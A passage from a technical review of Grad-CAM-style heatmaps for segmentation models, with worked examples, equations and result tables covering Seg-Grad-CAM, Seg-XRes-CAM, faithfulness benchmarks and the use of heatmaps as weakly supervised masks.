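$$B = \sqrt{\sum_i\lVert\delta_i\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose a sand patch has a vector of length 40, to which the sand feature contributes a length of 10. Zeroing the vector then changes it four times as much as removing the feature does, and may have a larger effect for that reason alone. Subtracting a quarter of the vector would make the two changes the same size, but it would no longer erase the patch. The experiment should therefore test changes of several sizes and also report the full removals.

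| Edit | Patches changed | What the edit reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Highlighted by Grad-CAM | The whole vector |
| Feature | All | The chosen SAE feature |
| Feature in one place | Highlighted by Grad-CAM | The chosen SAE feature |
| Random place | A random area of the same size and shape | The whole vector |
| Random direction | Same as for the feature | A random direction |
| Random SAE feature | Same as for the feature | Another SAE feature's direction |

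*Edits for a fair comparison, each with the same total size of change.*

The third edit shows what each method contributes. If it works as well as suppressing the feature everywhere, Grad-CAM found the patches that mattered. If it also leaves other properties of those patches intact, the SAE made the edit more precise than the heatmap alone could. The experiment has to subtract a fixed amount of the random SAE feature's direction, because most features are already zero in any given photo.

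The two change rates are not enough to measure this precision. Zeroing the sand patches could give a high target change rate and a low other change rate, because it leaves the other patches alone. But it would also damage everything else the activations encoded about the sand patches, such as their colour or whether they were wet. Measuring this damage requires separate classifiers for such properties, trained on unedited activations and run on the same patches before and after the edit. In the bird test, these classifiers could check whether the activations still encode the wing's shape after the edit removes its colour.

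The other change rate should also count every change of class. The counts the OSU NLP Group lists for patches outside class $c$ record only whether a patch became $c$, so a patch that changed from "sky" to "water" in the sand test would look unaffected.

The researchers should choose the features and the heatmap threshold on one set of photos and measure the effects on another. They should also write down the expected result of each edit in advance, such as a change from a blue jay to a species without blue feathers. Otherwise, they could too easily find a convincing explanation for whatever the model predicts. For the segmentation test, they also need to choose a single score for Grad-CAM to explain, because a segmentation model produces a score for every class at every pixel.

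## Explaining a segmentation model with Grad-CAM

A segmentation model with 21 classes computes about 13 million scores for a photo of 640 × 966 pixels. The user has to combine some of these scores into one target before Grad-CAM can compute a gradient.

Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, add up the scores for one class over a chosen set of pixels $M$. If $y^c_{ij}$ is the score for class $c$ at pixel $(i,j)$, their method, Seg-Grad-CAM, computes

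$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial \sum_{(i,j)\in M} y^c_{ij}}{\partial A^k_{uv}},\qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big).$$

Only the target differs from ordinary Grad-CAM. $M$ can be a single pixel, all the pixels of one object or the whole image.

According to a Captum tutorial, adding up a class's scores over the whole image can mislead. A pixel that the model labels "truck" may still have a high score for "bus", and the sum would then include evidence for a bus where the model didn't predict one. The tutorial therefore adds up the "bus" scores only at pixels where "bus" has the highest score.

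### The street-scene demonstrations

Vinogradova and colleagues tried their method on a U-Net trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. A U-Net has an encoder, which shrinks the feature maps step by step, and a decoder, which enlarges them until every pixel has a score. The coarsest feature maps, at the end of the encoder, are called the bottleneck. Skip connections carry finer feature maps directly from the encoder to the decoder so that the output can follow the outlines of objects.

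In one example, the researchers computed the heatmap at the bottleneck for a single pixel of the class "flat", which covers surfaces such as roads. The heatmap mostly marked other pixels of the same class. In another example, they added up the "sky" scores over the whole image, and the heatmap was strongest on a tree. They suggest that the tree may be highly informative for predicting sky.

The heatmaps varied a lot depending on the layer used. Those from the first layers showed edges. From the bottleneck to the output, they looked more and more like the class's scores and the finished segmentation. Vinogradova and colleagues found the bottleneck more informative than the end of the decoder.

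They also point out that the heatmap can extend beyond the chosen pixel's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence its score. The pixel determines only the channel weights, which Grad-CAM applies to feature maps that cover the whole image. Any highlight outside the receptive field is therefore wrong as an explanation of that pixel. The researchers suggest cropping the heatmap to the relevant area, but this wouldn't correct the values that remain. In a deep network, the receptive field may also be so large that cropping removes little.

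### Two cars and one question

The problem is easiest to see at the end of the network. Many segmentation models finish with a linear head that computes the scores at each location from the activations at that location alone:

$$y^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij} + b^c.$$

Suppose the user applies Seg-Grad-CAM to the feature maps just before this head. Raising an activation inside $M$ changes the target at the rate $w_k^c$, and raising one outside $M$ has no effect. If $|M|$ is the number of cells in $M$, the average over all $Z$ cells is

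$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{|M|}{Z}\,w_k^c.$$

The region has shrunk to a single number, its share of the image. Putting these weights into the heatmap formula gives, before the ReLU,

$$\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k_{ij} = \frac{|M|}{Z}\big(y^c_{ij}-b^c\big).$$

This is the class's score map over the whole image, minus a constant and multiplied by another constant. Rescaling removes the factor $|M|/Z$, so users get the same heatmap whichever region they ask about.

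Take a row of five cells that show road, a left car, road, a right car and sky. The network has two feature maps,

$$A^1 = (0,\,2,\,0,\,3,\,0),\qquad A^2 = (1,\,0,\,1,\,0,\,2),$$

and the class "car" has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −1. The "car" scores are then −2, 3, −2, 5 and −3.

To ask about the left car, the user sets $M$ to the second cell. The channel weights are 2/5 = 0.4 and −1/5 = −0.2, and the weighted sum is

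$$(-0.2,\;0.8,\;-0.2,\;1.2,\;-0.4).$$

After the ReLU and rescaling, the heatmap is (0, 0.67, 0, 1, 0). It marks the right car more strongly than the left one, although zeroing the right car's activations at this layer would leave the left car's score at 3. Asking about the right car, or even about why the road has a low "car" score, gives the same heatmap.

Enlarging the scores to the size of the image doesn't change this, because bilinear interpolation only takes weighted averages of neighbouring scores. Using probabilities as the target changes it a little, because the channel weights then also depend on the competing classes inside $M$, so two regions can give different heatmaps. But each feature map still has one weight for the whole image, so the right car can still light up.

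The DINOv2 model from the sand demonstration has this kind of head. Applying Grad-CAM to its final patch vectors would only redraw the scores that the model already outputs.

Moving back into the decoder helps less than one might expect. If the decoder consisted only of convolutions, with no ReLUs, every output pixel would depend on its surroundings in the same way, because a convolution uses the same weights everywhere. Summing the gradients over all cells would then give the same total for each pixel, apart from effects of the image's edges and the upsampling grid. The heatmap would be practically the same for every region, though no longer a copy of the score map. In a real decoder, differences between regions must therefore come mainly from the ReLUs and other nonlinear steps.

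### Keeping the gradients separate

The obvious repair is to multiply each activation by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does for classifiers. At the layer before a linear head, this gives

$$H^c_{ij} = \begin{cases} y^c_{ij}-b^c & \text{if } (i,j)\in M\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For the left car, the result is (0, 4, 0, 0, 0). The right car no longer appears, and adding the bias of −1 to the 4 gives the correct score of 3. But the user already knew that score. The heatmap reflects the model's last step exactly, without showing how the model recognised a car.

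An informative heatmap has to come from an earlier layer, where one cell can influence the output at many pixels. The gradient can then be nonzero outside $M$, so the road under the car can appear in the heatmap if the model uses it.

This has two drawbacks. Halving the resolution four times reduces a 256 × 256 image to a 16 × 16 grid, so a single cell may cover both a wheel and the road beside it. There are also now many nonlinear steps between the layer and the scores, so the product of gradient and activation is again only a first-order estimate.

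In a U-Net, the bottleneck carries only part of the information that reaches the decoder. The rest passes through the skip connections and doesn't show up in a heatmap computed at the bottleneck, so a dark area in that heatmap doesn't prove that the model ignored that part of the image.

Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, in *Seg-XRes-CAM*, let the user choose a compromise between separate and averaged gradients. Their method divides the grid of gradients into windows, replaces each window by its mean or its maximum, enlarges the result to the original grid and multiplies it by the activations:

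$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \text{Up}\Big[\text{Pool}\Big(\frac{\partial \sum_{(i,j)\in M}y^c_{ij}}{\partial A^k}\Big)\Big]\odot A^k\Big).$$

This method is the same as HiResCAM applied to a segmentation target when each window is one cell. It is the same as Seg-Grad-CAM when it uses mean pooling and one window as large as the feature map.

They compared Seg-XRes-CAM with Seg-Grad-CAM at the bottleneck of three models. DeepLabV3, a convolutional segmentation model, was tested on everyday photos. A U-Net and a model with a vision transformer encoder were tested on CT scans of abdominal organs. The regions to be explained included the right-hand bird in a photo, part of a liver, and, much like the example above, a point on the leftmost car. Seg-Grad-CAM's heatmaps showed little connection to the chosen region, while Seg-XRes-CAM's were more concentrated around it.

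For comparison, they used RISE, which needs no gradients. RISE covers the image with random masks, 2,000 of them here, and runs the model on each masked version. It scores each mask by the Dice coefficient between the new and original predictions in the region, which is twice their overlap divided by their combined size. The heatmap is the sum of the masks, weighted by these scores. By eye, the RISE heatmaps agreed better with those from Seg-XRes-CAM than with those from Seg-Grad-CAM.

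This is reasonable evidence that Seg-Grad-CAM ignores the region, which the formula already implies, but weaker evidence that Seg-XRes-CAM finds the right causes. A model can usually segment a bird only if the bird is visible, so RISE will mark the bird even if other parts of the image also matter. Any method that also concentrates on the region will appear to agree with RISE.

Hasany and colleagues also checked whether the highlighted area was enough to reproduce the model's prediction. They hid the parts of the image where the heatmap was below 0.2 and compared the new prediction for the region with the original one. Mean pooling sometimes kept so little of the image that the prediction failed completely. Max pooling kept more and preserved the prediction better. They list their narrow heatmaps as a flaw and suggest widening the highlighted areas afterwards.

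Larger windows bring back some of the original error. In the earlier example with position-specific weights, Grad-CAM gave its highest value to the cell that lowered the score. If the four cells of that example formed one window in a larger feature map, both mean and max pooling would produce the same error there. The windows only prevent the error from spreading across the whole image.

### Medical images

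Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation*, independently proposed the version without windows and called it Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM. They applied it to U-Nets trained on street scenes, dental X-rays and CT scans of kidney tumours.

For the class "car", Seg-Grad-CAM also marked sky, trees and parts of the street, while Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM marked only places related to cars. The contrast was greater in the medical images. For a single wisdom tooth or tumour, Seg-Grad-CAM gave heatmaps that the researchers could not interpret, while Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM marked the area around the tooth or tumour.

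All of this evidence is visual. Rheude and colleagues ask, for example, whether a tumour prediction comes from the tumour or from something else in the scan. A highlight on the tumour is limited evidence that the prediction comes from the tumour, because separate gradients favour the region being explained, $M$, by design, especially near the output. The heatmap may therefore reflect the location of $M$ more than what the prediction depends on.

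They also found that the method fails when the deepest feature map is too small, which happens with low-resolution images. These are common in work with 3D scans because memory is limited. The heatmap is also harder to interpret when the segmentation is wrong, which is when people most want an explanation.

### Finding the tip of a crack

In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026) went further and measured how well the heatmaps worked. In the metal fatigue tests they studied, cameras record how the surface of a metal sheet moves under load, and a U-Net uses these movements to mark the pixels at the tip of a growing crack.

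They report that heatmaps from the final decoder layers were uninformative, and attribute this to sparse activations with little variation. Another reason, suggested by the derivation for linear heads, is that a heatmap from the last layer can show little except the predicted tip. They instead averaged heatmaps from several encoder and bottleneck layers.

Talies and colleagues used the mean score over all the output pixels as their target because it keeps the most information. In the validation data, the annotated crack tip covers only 3 × 3 pixels of a 256 × 256 image, about 0.014% of the area, so nearly all the scores in the mean come from pixels with no crack tip. A heatmap for this target therefore doesn't specifically explain the pixels that the model marked.

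The heatmaps still did well in tests on one trained network. In the deletion test, the researchers added noise to the input, starting with the pixels the heatmap ranked highest, and measured how quickly the new segmentation diverged from the original. They also ran an insertion test and measured how much a heatmap changed between consecutive recordings and how few pixels were enough to restore the prediction.

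Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and two other gradient-based methods did significantly better than the gradient-free Score-CAM, Eigen-CAM and Ablation-CAM on deletion, insertion and the number of pixels needed. Both groups were similarly stable between recordings. The heatmaps differed more between methods than the researchers expected from work on classifiers, so the choice of method matters more for this segmentation model.

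The heatmaps also suggested that two networks with similar predictions may rely on different context. For an ordinary U-Net, Grad-CAM mainly marked the path the crack had already taken, where the measurements often contain artefacts. For a network with a different training design, it marked the area ahead of the crack tip, where fracture mechanics predicts high stress.

The researchers then trained new U-Nets with an extra loss term that pulled the Grad-CAM++ heatmap towards one of four patterns. Two followed the theoretical stress field, and two were deliberately misleading. They trained ten networks with each pattern and ten with no guidance.

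| Pattern for the heatmap | Validation loss | One connected region, other specimens | Deletion score, before and after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress field, on or off | 0.67 | 94% | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| Stress field, graded | 0.67 | 67% | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| Square in one corner | 0.70 | 78% | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Two corners, graded | 0.72 | 85% | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| No guidance | 0.72 | 86% | 0.60 → 0.60 |

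*Averages over ten networks, from Talies and colleagues. Lower is better for loss and deletion. The middle column gives the share of unlabelled recordings from specimens of a different size in which the network marked exactly one connected region.*

Guidance towards the stress field lowered the loss, and the on-or-off version also worked best on the new specimens. This supports the suspicion that the crack path was a poor source of evidence, but only weakly, because the graded version did worse than no guidance on those specimens and its results varied widely across ten networks. The researchers also selected each network at the point in training where its validation loss was lowest, so the losses show best-case performance.

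Training with the misleading patterns moved the heatmaps towards the corners, but the deletion scores got worse, which means that the marked pixels now mattered less to the prediction. The heatmaps had shifted more than the pixels the model relied on. A sensible heatmap is therefore no longer good evidence about a model that has been trained to produce one.

### When the rankings disagree

*XAI Evaluation Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compares six methods on a model that finds buildings, and Score-CAM performs by far the best. The model originally found 93.6% of the building pixels. After the researchers removed the parts of the image that scored above 0.4 in the Grad-CAM heatmap, it still found 85.7%. With Score-CAM, the figure fell to 49.1%.

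When they kept only the highlighted pixels, the model found 54.8% of the building pixels with Grad-CAM and 74.8% with Score-CAM. But it also mislabelled 72.9% of the non-building pixels as buildings with Grad-CAM and 45.8% with Score-CAM, compared with 1.4% before the masking.

Such a large rise suggests that the model often mistook the blanked-out surroundings for buildings, perhaps because a uniform patch resembles a flat roof. The filler may also have affected the removal test by leading the model to predict buildings that were no longer visible. The methods used the same threshold but may have highlighted different amounts of the image, and a method that highlights more has an advantage in both tests. Score-CAM's lead may therefore have little to do with better explanations.

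Score-CAM did especially badly in the crack-tip study. Talies and colleagues conclude that no general recommendation is possible, and that users have to test the methods on their own model and task.

The method that localises best on a model may also not be the one that represents its computation most faithfully. *TransUNet-GradCAM* (2025) compares Grad-CAM with attention rollout on a foot ulcer segmentation model with a transformer at its bottleneck. Grad-CAM gave sharper heatmaps that fitted the wounds better, but rollout was more faithful to the model's computation. When the researchers turned the heatmaps into regions with a threshold, the IoU with the annotated wounds was only 0.011 for Grad-CAM and 0.053 for rollout. They recommend treating both kinds of heatmap as coarse evidence, not outlines.

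### A benchmark for segmentation heatmaps

The benchmark in *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* covers more models and measures. It uses three pretrained segmentation models: DeepLabV3 and FCN, both built on ResNet-50, and the smaller LRASPP, built on MobileNetV3. The images come from two sets of everyday photos, Pascal VOC 2012 and SBD. For each photo, $M$ is the area annotated as the most common class other than background.

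Their basic score is the model's average probability for the class inside that area:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}p^c_{ij}(x).$$

They then select the 20% of the pixels inside $M$ with the highest heatmap values and replace them with a mean value. If $x_{\text{in}}$ is the resulting image, the target deletion drop is

$$\text{TDD} = \frac{s(x)-s(x_{\text{in}})}{s(x)}.$$

If the average probability falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the target drop is 0.25. A higher target drop means a more faithful heatmap. The off-target drop applies the same formula to the top 20% of the pixels outside $M$. The researchers want its absolute value to be small, and they report its ratio to the target drop as "leakage".

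The benchmark has three other measures. Insertion starts from an image of mean values and restores the same 20% of $M$. Stability is the average correlation between the heatmaps before and after small changes to the photo, such as noise, blur or a horizontal flip. Runtime is the time needed for one explanation.

Four methods took part. Pooled gradients are Seg-Grad-CAM. Element-wise gradients correspond to Seg-XRes-CAM with windows of one cell. Region masking hides one square of a fixed grid at a time and records how far $s$ falls. The researchers' own method, Dual-Evidence Attribution (DEA), combines the element-wise map $A_g$ with the region-masking map $A_r$:

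$$A_{\text{DEA}} = 0.65\,A_g\odot(1+0.35\,A_r)+0.35\,A_r.$$

When the gradients give 0.8 and masking gives 0.5, DEA's result is about 0.79. If masking gives 0 instead, the result is still 0.52, so DEA weakens a wrong highlight from the gradients but doesn't remove it. If the gradients give 0 and masking gives 0.8, the result is 0.28.

| Method | Insertion gain, SBD | Insertion gain, VOC | Result on the other measures |
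|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled gradients (Seg-Grad-CAM) | 0.281 ± 0.196 | 0.123 ± 0.094 | Lower target deletion drop than DEA in every run |
| Element-wise gradients | 0.226 ± 0.199 | 0.060 ± 0.009 | Most stable and fastest |
| Region masking | 0.097 ± 0.037 | 0.031 ± 0.013 | Highest target deletion drop, lowest off-target drop |
| DEA | 0.114 ± 0.047 | 0.074 ± 0.017 | Between element-wise gradients and region masking on deletion and stability |

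*Results from* Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*. Insertion gains are means and standard deviations over 11 runs on SBD and 6 on VOC. Higher is better.*

DEA had a higher target deletion drop than element-wise gradients in all 11 runs on SBD and all 6 on VOC. It also beat pooled gradients in all 9 comparisons on SBD and all 6 on VOC. DEA is much slower than either because region masking needs a separate run of the model for each square. The researchers recommend DEA when faithfulness matters more than speed, and element-wise gradients when an explanation is needed almost immediately.

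Seg-Grad-CAM's lead on insertion is only weak evidence in its favour. The researchers point out that insertion tends to favour broad heatmaps. Restoring pixels from all over an object probably gives the model more information about the object's shape than restoring the same number in one corner. The results for pooled gradients also varied widely between runs.

Region masking has an advantage on the deletion test because it works in almost the same way, hiding parts of the image and recording the fall in the same score that the benchmark uses. Its first place is therefore unsurprising, as is DEA's improvement over pure gradients, since DEA includes the masking results. The benchmark also lacks a random map as a control.

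The off-target measure has more serious problems. Element-wise gradients had an average off-target drop of 0.982 on VOC, mostly because of DeepLabV3, where the value was about 2.565, compared with about 0.265 for FCN and 0.116 for LRASPP. A probability can't fall by more than 100%, so values above 1 can only arise where hiding pixels outside the object raised the probability inside it. Dividing by the original score inflates these rises when that score is low. If the model had almost missed the object, with an average probability of 0.01, a rise to 0.05 counts as a change of 4.

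The measure also counts sensitivity to the surroundings against a heatmap. If a segmentation model relied on water to recognise boats, as the earlier classifier did, a faithful heatmap would rank the water highly and get a worse off-target score than one that ranked the surroundings at random. The target deletion test only ranks pixels inside the object. The benchmark can therefore identify heatmaps that find the important parts of an object, but it can't give a heatmap a better score for correctly showing that the model relies on context.

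### Showing that a model relies on context

The best reason to compute a heatmap for a segmentation model is still to investigate whether its predictions depend on context. The output already shows which pixels the model labels as car, but not whether those labels depend on the road. A Seg-Grad-CAM heatmap with highlights outside the object can suggest such a dependence, as it did with the tree and the crack path.

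There are at least two possible explanations for the highlighted tree, though. The model may use trees to recognise sky, or a channel that helps to detect sky may also respond strongly to leaves. In the second case, averaging the gradients would highlight the tree even if the tree had no influence on the sky pixels. Using element-wise gradients at the bottleneck would be a quick way to check. If the tree disappears from the heatmap, averaging was probably responsible.

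If the tree remains, testing whether it affects the sky scores requires changing the tree. Captum's tutorial runs this kind of test on a street photo. It first computes a Grad-CAM heatmap for "bus" on an 80 × 121 grid, then removes each predicted segment in turn, such as all the pixels labelled "person", and records the change in the total "bus" score. The bus itself mattered most. The background, the people and a region labelled "train" also supported the prediction, while removing the bicycle appeared to have no effect.

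The tutorial keeps the set of "bus" pixels fixed at the original prediction. If the set changed with each removal, the total could fall simply because it included fewer pixels. But the method gives one value to a whole segment, so it can't show which part of the background mattered. Large segments also tend to have larger effects, because removing them changes more of the image.

A stricter test would compare the suspected context with a control. Let $U$ be the tree and $M$ the sky, with no overlap between them, and let $x_U$ be the photo with the tree replaced. The effect of the tree is

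$$E(U) = s(x)-s(x_U),$$

where $s$ is the average "sky" probability in $M$. The researcher would compute the same quantity for a control area $U'$ of equal size and shape, at a similar distance from the sky and with the same kind of replacement. Only a clear difference between $E(U)$ and $E(U')$ points to the tree. The distance matters because a pixel's score usually depends more on its immediate surroundings, and because any filler next to the sky creates a new edge there.

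Counting how many sky pixels change class is also useful, because a fall in the average probability from 0.99 to 0.95 may be a real effect of the tree without changing the segmentation anywhere. For a more natural replacement, the researcher can put a building where the tree was and average the results over several buildings.

The reverse test adds the context where it doesn't belong. If pasting a tree beside a pale wall makes the model label the wall "sky", the tree influences the prediction even without any sky. This resembles the experiment with the source tag and the Ferrari. It needs a control too, such as pasting a lamp post in the same place.

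One photo isn't enough to draw a conclusion about the model. In *Leveraging Causal Reasoning Method for Explaining Medical Image Segmentation Models*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured how input regions and parts of the network influenced chosen areas of the segmentation. They found that several widely used models relied on markedly different strategies, and that even a single model's strategy varied between images. A test of whether a model uses context should therefore cover many images, including some where the usual context is missing, such as cars on grass or boats on trailers.

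## Using Grad-CAM heatmaps as segmentation masks

Drawing a mask around every object in a photo is slow, while labelling the photo "bird" takes seconds. Weakly supervised segmentation aims to produce masks from such image-level labels. Researchers train a classifier on the labels and use its CAM or Grad-CAM heatmaps as a first guess at where each object is. The heatmap only has to lead to a mask that fits the object and doesn't have to explain the model, as it did in the previous section.

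The usual procedure, described in *DiCLIP* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026), is to compute a heatmap for each labelled class, refine the heatmaps into pseudo-labels (masks that stand in for human annotation), and train a segmentation network on them. The network can smooth out errors that vary from photo to photo. But if the pseudo-labels leave out the tail of every bird, the network will probably learn to leave out tails.

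### Why a thresholded heatmap makes a poor mask

The simplest way to get a mask is to keep every pixel whose rescaled heatmap value reaches a threshold. Suppose a row of seven cells shows sky, a bird's tail, body, neck and head, a branch, and more sky. The heatmap for "bird" is

$$(0.1,\;0.3,\;0.5,\;0.8,\;1,\;0.4,\;0.1).$$

A threshold of 0.6 keeps only the neck and head, for an IoU of 2/4 = 0.5. A threshold of 0.25 keeps the whole bird and the branch, for an IoU of 4/5 = 0.8. At 0.05, the mask covers all seven cells and the IoU falls to 4/7 ≈ 0.57. No threshold gives a perfect mask, because the branch has a higher value than the tail.

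The tail has a low value because a classifier needs only the most distinctive parts of an object. If it can recognise birds by their heads, training does little to make it respond to the rest. *Beyond Discriminative Regions* (Maruf, Daw and colleagues, 2023) shows a CAM heatmap that mainly highlights a bird's head and barely covers its body. Some methods therefore hide the highlighted part so that the classifier has to use others, much as MaskTune does with shortcuts. Maruf and colleagues point out that these methods have no clear rule for when to stop. If they hide too much, only the background is left to highlight.

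The branch has a fairly high value in the heatmap because birds often sit on branches. Image-level labels can't separate an object from things that regularly appear with it. If every photo labelled "train" also shows rails, the label fits the rails as well as the train. If the classifier then uses the rails, a faithful heatmap has to include them, and so will a mask made from that heatmap.

The coarse grid causes further errors. The legs of a chair are often narrower than a 16 × 16 pixel cell, so the enlarged heatmap misses them or fills the space between them. When Draelos and Carin turned heatmaps into masks, the IoU was 12–15% for chairs and 14–16% for bicycles, but 40–48% for buses.

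Choosing the threshold is also a problem because finding the best one requires annotated masks, which weakly supervised segmentation is meant to avoid. *Exploring Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation Ensembles for Medical Imaging Systems* (Ostrowski, Prabakaran and Shafique, 2023) used Grad-CAM heatmaps directly as masks for brain tumours. With a low threshold, the heatmaps reliably covered the tumour but also much healthy tissue. Heatmaps from two classifiers had different errors, so the researchers kept only the pixels that both marked. They tried all pairs of thresholds in steps of 0.1 and kept the pair that worked best on the training scans.

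| Mask | mIoU, brain tumours | mIoU, prostate |
|---|---|---|
| Empty (all background) | 47.7% | 48.7% |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-34 | 50.7% | 63.8% |
| Grad-CAM, ResNet-50 | 52.1% | 61.4% |
| Pixels marked by both | 54.2% | 65.7% |
| Network trained on annotated masks | 69.2% | 76.7% |

*Results from Ostrowski and colleagues.*

An empty mask finds no tumour, so its score of 47.7% must come from the background. The score fits an average of two IoUs, 95.4% for the background and 0% for tumours. If the background's IoU stayed about the same, the best combination of heatmaps reached an IoU of only about 13% for tumours. The classifiers were right only about half the time, so their heatmaps may have contained little information about tumours. Two earlier weakly supervised methods scored 39.0% and 42.6% on the brain scans, worse than the empty mask.

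### Seed, expand and constrain

A heatmap is more useful if the segmentation network doesn't have to copy its outline. In 2016, Kolesnikov and Lampert introduced a training procedure that uses only the most strongly highlighted pixels as seeds and has a three-term loss.

The seed term asks the network to predict the right class at the seeds. If $S_c$ is the set of seed pixels for class $c$ and $p^c_u$ is the network's probability for that class at pixel $u$, this term is

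$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{seed}} = -\frac{1}{\sum_c |S_c|}\sum_c\sum_{u\in S_c}\log p^c_u.$$

Pixels outside the seeds don't count, so the network is free to extend the object beyond them.

The expansion term makes the object grow to a reasonable size. It combines the pixel probabilities for each class into one number, which should be high if the photo has that label and low otherwise. Using the maximum would produce objects that are too small, because a single confident pixel is enough. Using the mean would produce objects that are too large. The procedure instead sorts the $n$ probabilities from highest to lowest and gives each a smaller weight than the one before:

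$$G^c = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} d^{\,j-1}\,p^c_{(j)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} d^{\,j-1}},\qquad 0\le d\le 1.$$

Here, $p^c_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th highest probability. Setting $d$ to 0 gives the maximum and setting it to 1 gives the mean. For the probabilities 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, the maximum is 1, the mean is 0.375, and $d = 0.5$ gives about 0.67.

The boundary term compares the network's prediction with a version adjusted to the edges in the photo. A conditional random field makes this adjustment by favouring the same class for nearby pixels of similar colour. The network thus learns outlines that the heatmap could not have provided.

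Using this procedure on Pascal VOC 2012, Selvaraju and colleagues obtained an IoU of 49.6% when the network was trained with Grad-CAM seeds and 44.6% with CAM seeds. They note that the procedure fails to locate objects properly if the seeds are poor.

The five-point gain probably comes mostly from the choice of classifier, which Grad-CAM made possible, rather than from a better formula for finding objects. The CAM seeds came from a modified VGG-16 and the Grad-CAM seeds from the standard one. On a network that CAM can explain, the two heatmaps are identical apart from the ReLU.

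### When the less faithful heatmap makes the better mask

Draelos and Carin compared Grad-CAM with HiResCAM on networks for which HiResCAM provably shows what each location adds to the score. They turned the heatmaps into masks for the Pascal VOC validation photos without refinement. For each method, network and class, they tried thresholds from 0.02 to 0.98 and kept the one that scored highest, so the results are best cases.

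| Network | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 variant | 29.4% | 28.9% |
| ResNet-34 variant | 31.8% | 29.1% |

*Mean IoU over all pairs of image and class, from Draelos and Carin.*

Grad-CAM made slightly better masks overall, although its heatmaps were less faithful. The researchers suggest that Grad-CAM highlights areas beyond those the model used and so happens to cover more of the object. In one photo they worked through step by step, averaging the gradients gave more weight to feature maps that covered more of the object.

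This explanation doesn't fit every class. With the DenseNet variant, Grad-CAM did better for 11 classes and HiResCAM for 9. HiResCAM was ahead by 4.9 points for airplanes and 6.0 for birds, the two classes for which Grad-CAM's heatmaps were furthest from what that network used. With the ResNet variant, Grad-CAM did better for 13 classes and HiResCAM for 5, and they tied for the other two.

Draelos and Carin conclude that IoU must never be used to judge whether an explanation is correct. IoU measures localisation, which indicates faithfulness only if the model relies on the whole object and nothing else. People often want an explanation because they don't know whether it does. For the earlier classifier that relied on water, a faithful heatmap could have an IoU close to 0 with the boat.

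The same objection applies to asking people which heatmap fits the object better, since they are in effect estimating the IoU by eye. People also can't draw a better reference by marking what the model used, because they need the explanation to know what it used.

The argument against using IoU is convincing for ordinary photos and an unknown model. Draelos and Carin go further, saying that only a proof can establish that a method is faithful to a type of model. Proof is the strongest evidence, but experiments can also provide evidence, for example by measuring how much a heatmap overlaps a planted trigger.

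They also propose using IoU to infer what a model relies on. If a method is provably faithful, a high IoU suggests that the model relies on the object, and a low one that it relies on the surroundings. They take their own low scores as a sign that the networks partly used the background. That may be true, but a network that used only birds' heads would also score low, as would one whose grid was too coarse to follow the birds' outlines.

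### Masks from a vision transformer

*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer et al.) treated heatmaps from a vision transformer as masks and compared them with annotated outlines in 4,276 ImageNet photos from 445 categories. It thresholded each heatmap at its own mean, so choosing the threshold required no annotated masks.

Their own method starts with the attention map $A^{(b)}$ of each transformer block $b$, which records how strongly every vector draws on every other. It also computes a relevance $R^{(b)}$ for each attention value by passing the class score back through the network. It then multiplies relevance by gradient, keeps the positive part, averages over the attention heads and multiplies the results for all $B$ blocks:

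$$\bar{A}^{(b)} = I+\text{mean}_{\text{heads}}\big(\nabla A^{(b)}\odot R^{(b)}\big)^+,\qquad C = \bar{A}^{(1)}\bar{A}^{(2)}\cdots\bar{A}^{(B)}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ accounts for the connections that carry each vector past the attention step unchanged. The heatmap comes from the row of $C$ for the class token.

| Method | Pixel accuracy | Average precision | mIoU | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
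| Chefer and colleagues' method | 79.70 | 86.03 | 61.95 | 17.03 |
| Partial layer-wise relevance propagation | 76.31 | 84.67 | 57.94 | 19.64 |
| Attention rollout | 73.54 | 84.76 | 55.42 | 20.05 |
| Attention in the last layer | 67.84 | 80.24 | 46.37 | 23.99 |
| Grad-CAM | 64.44 | 71.60 | 40.82 | 34.06 |
| Full layer-wise relevance propagation | 51.09 | 55.68 | 32.89 | 41.94 |

*Results in per cent, from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*. The deletion score is the area under the accuracy curve as pixels disappear, for the predicted class. Lower is better for deletion, higher for the rest.*

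Grad-CAM scored more than 21 points below the new method in mIoU. A version of the new method that used only the last block still reached 59.93, so the choice of layer doesn't explain the gap. The result applies to one adaptation of Grad-CAM, which used the last layer's attention values as feature maps. *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) repeats the criticism that Grad-CAM's highlights on transformers are diffuse, but it takes its figure from Chefer and colleagues, so the figure isn't independent evidence.

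The six methods rank in the same order by mIoU and by deletion score, so mask quality and faithfulness can go together, perhaps because this transformer usually relied on the main object. But rollout, which gives the same heatmap whichever class the user asks about, still beat Grad-CAM by 14.6 points in mIoU. When a photo has one main object, a method can get a good mask score without identifying the evidence for a particular class. In the published examples with two objects, Grad-CAM was the only older method whose heatmaps changed with the class, although Chefer and colleagues did not find them convincing.

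### Replacing CAM with pixel gradients

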